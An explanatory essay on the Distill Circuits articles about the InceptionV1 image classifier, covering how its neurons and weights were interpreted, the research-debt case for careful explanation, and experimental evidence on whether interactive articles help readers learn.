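# The Distill Circuits articles on InceptionV1: how they explained a vision model, and what the format cost

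## InceptionV1 and the nine articles written about it

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. It learned to do this from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Google built it in 2014, and many papers call it GoogLeNet. Between March 2020 and April 2021, a small group of researchers, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, published nine short articles about it in Distill, a web journal for machine learning. The articles, which Distill called the Circuits thread, explain what individual parts of InceptionV1 respond to and how the weights connecting those parts produce those responses.

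InceptionV1 was six years old when the Circuits thread opened. Its size appealed to the researchers because, by their count, it has around 10,000 neurons, enough to do a hard task well but few enough that a group of people could hope to inspect them all.

### A convolutional layer in numbers

Most of InceptionV1 consists of convolutional layers. To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, and a convolutional layer slides smaller grids of numbers, the weights, across it. Here is a grid of nine weights beside a tiny grey image, in which a higher number means a brighter pixel:

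```
weights          image
-1   0   1       1   1   5   5   1
-1   0   1       1   1   5   5   1
-1   0   1       1   1   5   5   1
```

Lay the weights over the three leftmost columns of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it, and add up the nine products. Every row gives −1 + 0 + 5 = 4, so the total is 12. One step to the right the total is 12 again. At the last position the columns hold 5, 5 and 1, every row gives −5 + 0 + 1 = −4, and the total is −12. The layer then applies a rule named ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. The output is 12, 12, 0. These nine weights make a crude edge detector: it responds where the image goes from dark to bright, left to right, and gives nothing where the image goes from bright to dark. (A real layer also adds a constant to each total before the ReLU. It is zero here.)

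Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, photograph after photograph, in whatever direction makes the classifications more accurate. The resulting model needs explaining because nobody chose its weights by hand.

A layer has many such detectors side by side. The Circuits articles call each one a neuron, meaning the same weights applied at every position in the image (engineers usually say "channel"). The first layer works on pixels, and each later layer works on the outputs of earlier ones. A neuron deeper in the network therefore has a separate grid of weights for every neuron that feeds it, and it adds the products of those weights and outputs into a single total. Positive weights "excite" the neuron by raising the total, and negative weights "inhibit" it by lowering the total; both terms are borrowed from neuroscience.

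Each neuron is labeled by its layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 in the layer mixed3b. The five earliest layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b) hold 1,056 neurons in total, including 256 in mixed3a and 480 in mixed3b. Most of the detailed work in the thread concerns these five layers.

### Features, circuits and two ways of looking at a neuron

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a wheel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opens the thread, uses the term a little more widely. There, a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. One of the essay's examples ends in a neuron that responds to cars in mixed4c, a layer past the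 middle of the network. Window detectors excite this neuron from the top of its grid and wheel detectors from the bottom.

The articles use two kinds of picture to show what a neuron responds to. A feature visualization is an artificial image made to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's output. Any structure in the finished image is there because it raised that output, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had applied this method to InceptionV1 three years earlier. A dataset example is a real photograph, or a crop of one, that produces one of the neuron's highest outputs.

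Feature visualizations and dataset examples each make up for a weakness in the other. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of conference slides, Olah (2020) discusses neuron 4b:409, whose dataset examples are dog heads. Based on those photographs alone, the neuron could be detecting snouts or the kind of fur that grows on heads. Its feature visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur in roughly their proper arrangement, which favours the dog-head reading. Dataset examples, in turn, are ordinary photographs, so they guard against reading too much into a strange synthetic image.

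Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, 4e:55 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether some subtle shared property might explain this and concluded that none does. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues attribute many of these neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over several neurons that mainly represent other features, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons.

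### The Clarity team and its three claims

The people behind the thread worked mainly in OpenAI's Clarity team. In 2018 Chris Olah began tracing what neurons do back to their weights, and Gabriel Goh and then Nick Cammarata extended the work to more neurons and deeper circuits. They organised it around the almost naive question of what happens if one goes through a network neuron by neuron and tries to understand each one and its connections.

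Olah described the aim as reverse engineering in two "not at all easy steps", first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them. The neurons come first because a weight can't be interpreted without knowing what the neurons it connects do. By the time of those slides, the team estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage in the early layers. There was no outside standard for "quite well".

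*Zoom In* makes three claims, which its authors call speculative. Their precedent was the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two are still in textbooks, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it was worth stating a strong version of a belief even at the risk of similar embarrassment.

*Zoom In* claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study them rigorously. This was disputed in 2020. Other researchers had argued that image networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice, and that neurons which look meaningful often are not. *Zoom In* answered with worked examples and with its authors' experience of thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, which is hard for anyone else to check. The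 word "direction" also makes the claim more flexible, because a neuron that makes no sense alone may still be a mixture of features that do. Later evidence suggests that this flexibility was at least partly justified. Gorton (2024) studied the same five early layers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a set two to eight times the size of the layer. The study found that at least some neurons that nobody had been able to interpret contribute to interpretable features.

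The claim about circuits is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously. This claim is easier to test, because anybody who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Olah reports such a test, in which the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks and the network then misclassified right-facing animals. Olah and colleagues concede that a true statement about a dozen neurons covers far less than a statement about what the whole classifier will do, but they hope that enough small statements will add up to one.

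Universality, the boldest of the three claims, is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. It also had the weakest support, and "Zoom In" calls its evidence anecdotal. The researchers had found the same couple of low-level features in other well-known image networks, including AlexNet and several residual networks, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. If universality holds, a catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons is the start of something like a periodic table for vision. Otherwise, the findings apply only to InceptionV1, and researchers would have to choose a few important models and study each from scratch.

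### The nine articles

In order of publication:

1. Olah and colleagues, in *Zoom In* (March 10, 2020), set out the three claims, with curve detectors, dog heads and cars as examples.
2. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), sort the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into groups.
3. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, in *Curve Detectors* (2020), argue that ten neurons in mixed3b detect curves, each in its own range of orientations.
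4. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (December 8, 2020), show that many neurons are rotated, rescaled, recoloured or mirrored copies of one feature, and that the weights between them have matching symmetries.
5. Schubert and colleagues, in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (January 27, 2021), describe fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other.
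6. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, in *Curve Circuits* (January 30, 2021), read the method of curve detection off the weights and rebuild it by hand.
7. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Visualizing Weights* (February 4, 2021), collect the team's techniques for drawing the weights between hidden layers.
8. Voss and colleagues, in *Branch Specialization* (April 5, 2021), find that where a layer divides into parallel branches, neurons with related jobs gather in the same branch.
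9. Petrov, Voss and colleagues, in *Weight Banding* (April 8, 2021), trace horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer to a design choice in the network.

Most of the articles study small groups of neurons, which the authors came to see as a limitation. The articles on equivariance, branches and banding look for structure on a larger scale.

The team could study branches simply by counting neurons. InceptionV1 contains nine blocks that each split into four branches, which run in parallel without access to one another's results. In mixed3b, Voss and colleagues found all 30 curve-related neurons in one branch that holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰, so low that even a fair amount of mislabelling would not make chance a plausible explanation. The cause could still be more mundane, because this branch also has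 the largest grids of weights, 5×5, and large grids might suit curves. Voss and colleagues reply that the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, one layer earlier, has no curve detectors and specialises in colour. This is a good reply, though it rests on only two layers.

Weight banding began as a suspected bug. Ludwig Schubert noticed that the weights in the last convolutional layer formed horizontal stripes, unlike those anywhere else in the network. Petrov and colleagues then built a simplified network that produced the same stripes and altered it one piece at a time. When they trained it on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too, so the pattern reflected something about the photographs. They also removed global average pooling, a step near the end that averages each neuron's output over all positions and so discards where in the image anything was. The stripes vanished. They hypothesize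 that the network uses the stripes to preserve information about vertical position before the averaging destroys it. Both changes had the same effects on InceptionV1 and two other standard networks, except that VGG19 kept its stripes without the pooling. Petrov and colleagues said they had no recommendation for people who design networks.

### The thread and its rules

A thread was a new format for Distill, a growing collection of short articles and commentary on one narrow topic. The Circuits thread asked for papers on a single circuit or a small family of features, a much narrower scope than is usual for machine-learning papers, and asked readers to treat the contents as early, exploratory research. Anyone could join an open channel on Distill's Slack and propose an article. The thread's existing authors decided what to include, and an editor who wasn't involved in the work settled disagreements.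 Distill also invited experts in neighbouring fields to write critical commentary, to appear alongside the articles.

The project was open to outsiders, but few became authors. Olah counted more than 300 members in the Slack channel in 2020, about 20 of them active. By January 2021, according to *Curve Circuits*, the whole Distill Slack had more than 600. Only nine people signed the nine articles, and two of them, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, became authors through their work on a code notebook for *Visualizing Weights*. Most of the others used the channel to read and comment on drafts, and the acknowledgements name many of them.

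The commentary was fairly friendly, although it was described as "critical". Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the comment that accompanies *Branch Specialization* and did not dispute its finding. They were struck that the specialisation emerged without any rule specific to a branch, whereas many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. They also asked whether artificial networks could yield predictions that a laboratory might test on brains.

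Distill said the thread format might be great or terrible, and planned to run two threads before deciding. The journal went on hiatus in July 2021, three months after the ninth article.

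## The research-debt argument for explanatory articles

The case for putting so much work into explanation is older than the Circuits thread. In *Research Debt*, a short essay in Distill, Olah and Carter (2017) compare learning a research field to climbing a mountain. Each newcomer struggles up through all the earlier research and then adds a few stones at the top, which makes the next person's climb longer. Olah and Carter think most of the climb is avoidable, although researchers tend to regard it as a rite of passage. They argue that outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks could serve as stairs. Chris Olah wrote most of the essay and Shan Carter illustrated it; both later wrote for the Circuits thread.

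The title adapts the programming term "technical debt", which means the problems programmers create when they write code quickly and leave the tidying for later. Research debt builds up when researchers publish an idea without doing the work to make it easy to understand. Everyone who wants to use the idea then has to do that work separately.

Olah and Carter list four kinds of research debt, which the *distillation and pedagogy* reference page on the LessWrong forum quotes in full. Poor exposition is the familiar kind, where an important idea has no good explanation and every reader has to struggle. Undigested ideas are those for which nobody has yet found the analogies and language that would make them simple, so rewording the paper won't fix them. Bad abstractions and notation are early choices that a field never revisits, such as the convention that an object with extra electrons is negative.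 Noise is the mass of papers that nobody can easily filter or summarise. Olah and Carter think experts mostly encounter research debt as noise, when they want a one-sentence summary of a paper and have to struggle through all of it to get one.

A trained network like InceptionV1 is an extreme case of undigested material, because every weight is visible and none is explained. Research debt is hard to clear because digesting ideas takes so much work. Olah and Carter warn against thinking of explanation as polish, since refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it did. For the same reason, they argue that a single textbook writer can't rework every idea in a field from scratch, and that less skilled outsiders can't do it for the researchers.

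### One author, many readers

The quantitative part of the essay starts from a tradeoff: an author can work hard to make an explanation easy to follow, or do the minimum and leave the work to readers. Olah and Carter call this work interpretive labour.

Moving an hour of labour from reader to author gains nothing when there is only one reader, but it gains a lot when there are many, because the author explains once while each reader has to work out the idea separately. According to the essay, Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, and saving each of them one second would save humanity 30 hours (100,000 seconds is closer to 28 hours).

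Olah and Carter then extend the argument to a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own ideas, regardless of the group's size, and *b* hours understanding each colleague's. One researcher's total is therefore roughly *a* + *b*N hours, and the group's total grows with the square of N. More careful writing raises *a* and lowers *b*. This may not be worthwhile in a group of three, but in a group of three hundred even a small cut in *b* saves more time than a large rise in *a* adds.

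If nobody reduces the work needed to understand existing research, keeping up eventually takes more hours than anyone has, and researchers cope by specialising. On this account, the quality of explanation limits how large a field can grow before it splits into subfields whose researchers can no longer follow each other's work.

Few researchers write such explanations, even though they save readers more effort in total than they take to write. Olah and Carter think this is because taking time away from getting results isn't worth a researcher's while. Colleagues don't count explanation as a real research contribution, so someone who wants to specialise in it has no career path, few places to learn and few examples to copy. Olah and Carter don't think researchers dislike explaining, and they say that wanting to make work look difficult or to slow down competitors doesn't fit most of the good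 researchers they know. They presented Distill as part of the remedy. They offer no data for this diagnosis beyond their own experience, but it does follow from the fact that the author does the work of explaining while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

### A break-even sum

The essay doesn't give a rule for when an explanation is worth its cost, but its reasoning implies one. Let R be the number of readers, *s* the hours that a better explanation saves each of them, and A the extra hours it costs the author. The effort pays when

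R × *s* > A.

Suppose a plain write-up of a result would take 100 hours and a carefully explained version 400, so A is 300. These hours and the first three reader counts below are invented. Dividing 300 hours by the number of readers gives the time each reader must save to offset the author's extra hours.

| Readers | Saving needed per reader |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11 seconds |
| 20,000 | 54 seconds |
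| 1,000 | 18 minutes |
| 300 | 1 hour |
| 20 | 15 hours |

The last two rows use the total and active membership of the Circuits Slack channel in 2020. Anyone could read the articles for free, so they presumably had many more readers than that. Still, an article about fifteen neurons in one layer of an old image classifier won't attract as many readers as a tutorial on a popular method. Olah's example of the one-second saving depends on a large readership, so it is a poor guide to the Circuits case.

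A narrow article can still save as much time as it took to write if a few readers each save many hours. Someone who wants to study the same layer might well save 15 hours or more by starting from the Clarity team's labels instead of inspecting every neuron again. A reader who is merely curious about neural networks saves no time, because they would never have done the inspection. They may learn something valuable, but this calculation includes only time saved. The time-saving argument for the Circuits articles therefore depends on the small number of people who would go on to do similar work.

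The estimate of the author's time, A, is uncertain too. Olah and Carter say that failing to explain an idea well is often a sign of not understanding it, and that better notation and pictures help people think as well as communicate. If so, some of the 300 hours are research that the author needed to do anyway, and A is smaller than it looks by an unknown amount. Time spent finding out that a label is wrong clearly counts as research, unlike time spent making a figure work on a phone.

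The sum also assumes that *s* is positive. Distill's articles differed from ordinary papers in their writing, diagrams and interactive figures. A reader can spend time on the interactive figures without learning any faster.

### The claims made for interactive articles

Distill published a defence of interactive articles while the Circuits thread was running. In *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, Hohman, Conlen and colleagues (2020) drew on more than sixty examples and identified five strengths of the medium: connecting people with data, making systems playful, prompting readers to reflect, personalising what they read, and reducing cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands). They claimed that interactive articles increase learning and engagement compared with static ones. Fred Hohman more modestly described a "moderate boost in information retention" in one of Storybench's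 *Behind the Scenes Interviews*.

Much of the support for interactive articles comes from studies of single features. Psychologists have found that a quiz improves later recall and that people learn better from a lesson in short segments, but a printed textbook can include both of these too. Hohman and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had done little to evaluate whole interactive articles. One of the few figures from a large publisher was discouraging. The New York Times had said that only a fraction of its readers interacted with anything on the page.

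Matthew Conlen, one of the four authors, included a version of the article in his doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021). He says there that making an interactive article is closer to building a website than to writing a blog post, and that it often takes significantly more time than an academic paper. In the worst case, the controls distract readers or go unused and the time spent building them is wasted, so in the sum A is large and *s* may be zero.

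### Experiments on interactive explanations

The cleanest comparison comes from an early paper, *exploRNN* (2020), which describes an interactive web page that teaches recurrent neural networks. These networks process a sequence one step at a time. The page's developers tested it on 37 students from a university deep learning course. They randomly gave some students the page and the others a text with figures, formulas and the same information. Afterwards everyone answered eleven open questions.

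The developers expected the interactive group to do better on recall, comprehension and transfer (applying the material to a new case). The text group did better on recall, with about 80% against 63%, and the groups were level on comprehension at about 65%. The interactive group scored 68% against 58% on transfer, but with so few students the gap could easily be chance. Students chose how long to study, and both groups took a little over 40 minutes, so the interactive page saved no measurable time. Students liked the interactive page far more, and reported less effort caused by the way it presented the material.

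The recall result is weak. The text group scored higher on motivation, which the researchers tried to correct for. The reported p-value, the probability of a gap this large if the format made no difference, is 0.028, which matches a calculation that counts gaps in one direction only. A fair test of a result that contradicts the prediction counts both directions, which gives about 0.056. The safest reading is that students enjoyed the interactivity but it made no clear difference to their learning.

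A larger and more recent experiment favours the interactive version. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a web page that runs GPT-2, an early language model, in the reader's browser. Readers can enter their own text, change settings and watch the model's predictions change. In a study reported at a conference in April 2026, 90 people who knew little about generative AI each spent up to 45 minutes on this page, a well-known blog post or a popular video series. They then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. Users of the interactive page got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

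This is good evidence that the page teaches beginners well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. The blog post and the videos were made by other people and differed from the page in many ways. Users gave their highest rating to the guided tour, a series of text cards that leads them through the page step by step. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for reasons such as failing attention checks or spending five minutes or less on the material, so the result describes people who persisted. The controls may still have helped, since scores were comparatively low for the one topic that had no interactive element of its own, but that topic may just be hard.

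People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as users of the interactive page did, but then did worse on the quiz. A reader's statement that an article was clear is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything from it.

Cho and colleagues distinguish their own tool from articles like Distill's, where they say readers mostly follow a fixed storyline and can't freely change the inputs. Even if the controls were the whole reason for the 73.3%, the Circuits articles would give readers less control.

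Researchers usually search a technical article for specific information. Neither experiment resembles this, but *Connecting the Dots* (2026) comes closer. It added clickable points to the figures in a published computer-science paper and linked them to short descriptions and to the relevant passages in the text. Eighteen undergraduates, nine with the links and nine without, had 25 minutes to read the paper and answer ten open-book questions. The group with the links gave more correct and more complete answers. Their advantage was clearest when the necessary detail was two or four paragraphs away from the figure. For one question the detail was 62 paragraphs away, in an appendix, and only one of the eighteen got full marks from both graders.

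The links didn't make the students measurably faster. The gain in quality is also less certain than the p-value of 0.00003 would imply, because the test treated about 175 answers as independent even though each student supplied up to ten. The researchers also switched off the browser's search function in both versions. Someone reading an ordinary PDF would have used it to find those stray details, so the plain version in the experiment was harder to use than a real PDF.

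Readers who get stuck can now ask a chatbot, an option Olah and Carter could hardly have considered in 2017. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) compared a chatbot with mathematical proofs that produce worked examples on request. People requested an average of 10.8 examples from the explorable proofs but sent the chatbot an average of only 2.8 queries, and their answers about the explorable proofs were more correct and more detailed. The researchers think easy, fast interaction made the difference, although they allow that novelty may have played a part. If the result holds up, purpose-built explanations are still useful to readers who have a chatbot. But the break-even calculation would now have to use the saving over a chatbot, which may well be smaller than the saving over a badly written paper.

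Where researchers have found a clear difference in time, the interactive version was slower. *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026) tested three versions of a cancer treatment timeline on 112 people. They answered 82% of the questions correctly with the original static timeline. A redesigned static timeline raised this to 87%, but an interactive version brought it back down to 81%. People took 32 seconds per question with the interactive version, compared with 26 for the static redesign, and were less confident in their answers.

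*Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) found a similar penalty. People who used an interactive visualization of a privacy policy spent substantially longer on the comprehension questions than people who read plain text, but were no more accurate. Scrollytelling, in which the graphics change as the reader scrolls through a fixed story, matched or beat the other formats on comprehension and took about as long as plain text.

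Looking up a fact in a privacy policy is very different from understanding a neural network, so these two results deserve only limited weight. But they fit with the popularity of the guided tour in Transformer Explainer. Good drawings and a sensible order seem to help more reliably than interactive controls do. That is mildly encouraging for the Circuits articles, which rely heavily on diagrams and on the order in which they introduce neurons and weights.

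### How many readers use the controls

Participants in an experiment use the controls because somebody has asked them to study the page. Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*, instead recorded what ordinary visitors did in more than 50,000 sessions with three interactive articles. The articles covered musical rhythm, how to tune a guitar, and dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques for drawing complicated data on a flat page. The figures below are for visitors on desktop and laptop computers and come from Conlen's thesis.

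| Article | Median time on page | Reached the end | Used a control | Used another control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played a rhythm | 54% used a sound link in the text |
| Dimensionality reduction | 116 seconds | 76% | about 45% opened details of an algorithm | about 15% then explored the resulting picture |
| Guitar tuning | 78 seconds | 45% | 23% tuned all six strings | 2% adjusted the beat-frequency example |

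Visitors readily used a control when it was the main attraction, such as a wheel that plays a rhythm, but mostly ignored controls that offered more depth. The article on dimensionality reduction, the closest of the three to Distill's subject matter, had a slider that changed how the data was arranged. The typical reader never touched it, and only about 5% went back and forth between the slider and the pictures it rearranged, which was its intended use. Of the readers who reached the end, 41% never clicked to see the alternative algorithms. On phones, where many of the features were disabled, the median visit to each article lasted between 20 and 41 seconds.

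These numbers affect R in the break-even sum, because someone who leaves after half a minute has hardly read the article. On the dimensionality-reduction article, a quarter of desktop visits lasted longer than about six and a half minutes. If only that quarter counts, the 20,000 readers in the invented example become 5,000, and the time each must save rises from 54 seconds to 3.6 minutes, which is still modest. With 1,000 readers, the same correction raises the required saving from 18 minutes to 72.

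The three articles drew casual readers from Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. People who seek out an article on curve detectors are probably more patient, but no study appears to have logged readers of the Circuits articles or tested what they learned, so the size of the difference is unknown. Researchers have tested whether people can read feature visualizations, but someone can read each picture correctly and still not follow the argument built on it.

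A proper test would need a plain version of the Circuits articles for comparison, and none existed because the articles were the original reports of their findings. Students in the exploRNN experiment could learn the same material from a plain text because recurrent networks were already a textbook subject. For Circuits, an experimenter would first have to present the same evidence in an ordinary PDF, then give each version to a separate group of researchers who knew neither. The useful measure would be how long each group needed before it could correctly predict what happens when someone removes a neuron or changes a weight.

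## Neuron families, and pictures used as names

The thread's second article, the overview of early vision, sorts all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers. Hundreds of neuron numbers are hard to remember, so the Clarity team replaced each number with a small picture, the neuron's feature visualization. Unlike a label such as 3b:379, which gives only the neuron's location, a picture of a curve gives the reader a first guess at what the neuron responds to and is easier to recognise in another diagram.

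The team compared these pictures to variable names in a computer program. Renaming `x7` as `price` makes the program easier to read, even though the name doesn't capture everything about the variable. Likewise, the team did not claim that a picture captures a neuron's whole behaviour.

The team grouped the neurons into families because readers would otherwise face 1,056 separate pictures. Often a dozen neurons in a layer detect the same thing in different orientations or colours, so a reader who understands one can skim the rest. Clicking a neuron's picture shows its strongest connections, to 50 neurons in the layer before and 50 in the layer after. The team offered this as a check on cherry-picking, because it includes connections that nobody selected for the article. The check helps only readers who click, and judging by Conlen's logs, most casual readers probably won't.

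### From stripes to fur in five layers

The first three layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, hold 320 neurons. Most of conv2d0 belongs to two families: Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, and colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one colour next to a very different one. *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a review of the overview in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, puts the two families' share of the layer at 85%. Researchers already knew both families from the first layers of other vision networks, but InceptionV1's versions are messier than usual. The team suspected, though they had no way of knowing, that the corrections made during training had reached the earliest layers only weakly, because Google built the network before techniques such as batch normalisation made deep networks easier to train.

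Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. The small edge detector from the first worked example shows why. Its weights of −1, 0 and 1 gave outputs of 12, 12 and 0 on the grey image, so it missed the place where bright turned to dark. Reversing every sign produces a detector that catches that place and misses the others. A neuron in the next layer can add the two:

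```
weights -1  0  1     12  12   0
weights  1  0 -1      0   0  12
sum                  12  12  12
```

The sum is a crude complex Gabor, the family the team identifies in conv2d1. A complex Gabor responds to an edge at one angle whichever side is dark, and small shifts in the edge's position barely change its response. Neuroscientists use the name "complex cells" for brain cells that behave similarly. Each conv2d1 neuron connects to each neuron in the previous layer through a single weight instead of a grid, so it can only combine the outputs of earlier neurons at the same position.

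In conv2d2 the weights form 3×3 grids, which lets the network arrange earlier features in space. About a quarter of the layer's neurons are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one long line than to a Gabor pattern. The layer also has tiny curve detectors, corner detectors and a single very small circle detector. These names are already approximate, because all these neurons fire moderately for incomplete versions of their feature. For example, a small curve that runs alongside a line detector's preferred line activates it somewhat.

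Nine of the 256 neurons in layer mixed3a separate black and white from colour. Earlier colour neurons compare a colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow, whereas these compare colour with its absence. Almost all of a black-and-white detector's large weights are negative weights from colour neurons, so any colour inhibits it. It computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 ...). The team thought these neurons might help with greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

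Another family in mixed3a, the triangle detectors, shows that a name can describe what makes a neuron fire without describing how the network uses it. Triangles do excite these neurons, but later layers often seem to use them simply to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other neurons to find the outline of a convex shape.

With 480 neurons, mixed3b is the largest of the five layers and the hardest to sort. The weights show that its boundary detectors combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, including a change of colour and the output of the high-low frequency family from mixed3a, and that they respond to a change in either direction. In their pictures and dataset examples, these neurons look like another set of edge or curve detectors, so a reader with only the pictures would have misnamed them.

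Other mixed3b neurons detect fur that parts, like hair on a head. The network builds them from simpler fur neurons in mixed3a, placed so that their directions converge. The team thought this family was probably peculiar to ImageNet, which has a great many pictures of dogs. A frustrating number of neurons don't belong to any family. Some seem to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things, so neither a simple name nor a specific one suits them.

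### Sorting by hand

The taxonomy grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. To label a neuron, the team looked at its feature visualization and dataset examples, the weights that build it from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. They studied some neurons in enough detail to fill whole articles and many others for only a few minutes, though even five minutes each for 1,056 neurons adds up to 88 hours.

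The team called the families ad hoc and said they were mainly meant to help researchers find their way around. They suspected that some families were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or groupings they had little confidence in. They followed the example of Dmitri Mendeleev, who is supposed to have found the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them, though some historians doubt that he used cards. Biologists also classified species long before they had a theory of evolution to explain the classes.

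These precedents are encouraging but selective, since classifications that led nowhere tend to be forgotten. The team listed among their open questions the possibility that their taxonomy was useful but "ultimately somewhat arbitrary." The reviewer at Dynamically Typed repeated that warning, but after an hour exploring the groups thought this was one of the most promising lines of research on explaining AI.

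Net Dissect, an existing automatic alternative, labels a neuron by comparing its activity with a fixed list of concepts that people have marked in photographs. The team often disagreed with its labels in mixed3b. When a neuron's dataset examples plainly showed curves, boundaries or eyes, Net Dissect often matched it weakly to something else, such as a whole object that such an early layer could hardly detect. Its best match for neuron 372 was "cat", but the team thought the neuron detected left-pointing whiskers.

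Both labels may be partly right, because images with whiskers usually show cats. "Left-pointing whiskers" is the better explanation if it holds, since it also predicts how the neuron will respond when a cat faces right or turns its back. Testing the neuron on photographs of such cats would show whether it does. A few minutes' inspection leaves little time for such tests, so many of the labels rest on the team's visual judgment.

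### Groups that appear in the branches

Training decides which features form in which branch, so if the families were purely a convenience for readers, we would not expect their members to gather in the same branch. The most extreme case is the curve-related neurons, which gather in one branch of mixed3b. Voss and her co-authors report in *Branch Specialization* that all nine black-and-white detectors are also in a single branch, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, which holds only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons.

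That branch contains an eighth of the layer's neurons. If the nine neurons had been assigned to branches independently and at random, the chance of all nine landing there would be one in 8⁹, or about one in 134 million. Voss and her co-authors put it at less than one in 10⁸. They calculated this after noticing the pattern, which makes a coincidence look less likely than it was, but even with a thousand opportunities to find one, the chance would be only about one in 134,000. A more serious worry is that Olah led the sorting and was also the first to notice the branch pattern, while browsing neurons in an early version of Microscope, an online catalogue of them. Knowing which branch a neuron is in may influence how someone labels it. This probably did not matter much with features as distinct as colour and curves.

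The branches support broad groupings better than individual families. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b contains all 30 curve-related neurons, but it also has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which build on the same earlier features as the curve-related neurons. Voss and her co-authors suggest a feedback loop in training, in which the first half of a branch forms features that the second half can use, and the second half develops whatever those features make easy. This would put related families in the same branch without separating them from one another.

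It is also possible that branches create the groups instead of revealing them. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off much of the interest in deep learning, had its first two layers split into two halves so it could train on two graphics processors. Its developers found black-and-white Gabor filters in one half and colour detectors in the other. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other networks, or train on photographs of places.

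Voss and her co-authors tested whether the division exists without branches by analysing the weights between the first two convolutional layers of a version of InceptionV1, a part of the network that has no branches. They dropped the signs, so that only the strength of each connection counted, and applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, meaning that the two kinds tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second strongest appeared to be frequency, or how fine a visual pattern the neuron responds to.

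From this they predicted that a network with more than two branches would divide by frequency as well as by colour. They built a small network with its first layer split into four branches. One branch came out fine-grained and black-and-white, one medium and mostly black-and-white, one medium and coloured, and one coarse and coloured. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but this was one small network, and they claimed only that the prediction "may be true".

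The team had no complete taxonomy for the layers after mixed3b, so it could not count families by branch there. It could say only that the 5×5 branch of mixed4a seemed to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. Bozoukov returned to those layers in 2025 in *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, using the kind of auxiliary network that Gorton had used on the early layers to study directions rather than single neurons. Bozoukov reports examples of specialisation in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, in the 5×5 branch and in one 1×1 branch.

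Bozoukov also found that similar features tend to sit in branches with the same grid size from layer to layer. This supports the existence of the groups but complicates the explanation for them. The best argument against grid size determining the groups was that the 5×5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b specialise in different things. If the later layers are consistent, unlike those two, grid size may matter more than the early layers suggested.

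Using sparse autoencoders, Gorton found curve detectors in the early layers that are missing from the family of single neurons. A family in the overview therefore lists only the neurons that closely match a feature, and the layer may represent other members as mixtures of neurons. The overview has no pictures of those members because it gives one picture to each neuron.

### A name with three meanings

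Most of the neurons described so far have roughly one meaning each, but the polysemantic neuron 4e:55, several layers further on, has three. According to Olah and colleagues, its feature visualizations show them separately, as a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars.

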